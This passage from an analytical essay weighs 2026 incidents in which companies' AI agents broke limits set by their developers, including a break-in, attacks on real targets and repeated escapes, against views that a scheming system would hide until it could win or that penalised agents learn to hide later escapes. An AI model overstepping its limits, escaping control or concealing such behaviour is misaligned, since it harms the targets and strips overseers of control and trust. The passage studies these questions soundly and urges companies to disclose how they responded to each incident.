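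The break-in was one of several incidents in 2026 in which companies' agents went beyond the limits their developers had set. Advocates of iteration can fairly call these incidents correctable tries, because people noticed them and developers stopped the agents, added safeguards and in some cases paused training. The incidents also count against one of Alfour's predictions. He doubted that there would be useful warnings, because he expected a system to behave well in the real world until it thought it had enough power to win. These agents attacked real targets while people could still stop them. However, an agent that wants a better test score has less reason to wait than one planning a takeover, so the incidents are weak evidence about whether a scheming system would give itself away.

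People who distrust iteration can also point out that similar behaviour recurred after developers had responded. Christiano's account of reward-seeking models predicts this because, as in the weekly ratings example, patches don't change the system's aim, so an agent penalised for one escape may learn to hide the next.

The recurrence is weaker evidence for this account than it may seem, because tighter limits on what an agent can reach do not change what it is trying to do. A new escape after such a fix may only mean that the limits were still too loose. Christiano's worry would have much more support if a model escaped again, in a way that was harder to see, after developers had trained it not to. Companies could help settle this by publishing, after each incident, whether they changed the limits or the training, and how any retrained model behaved in situations unlike the original incident.
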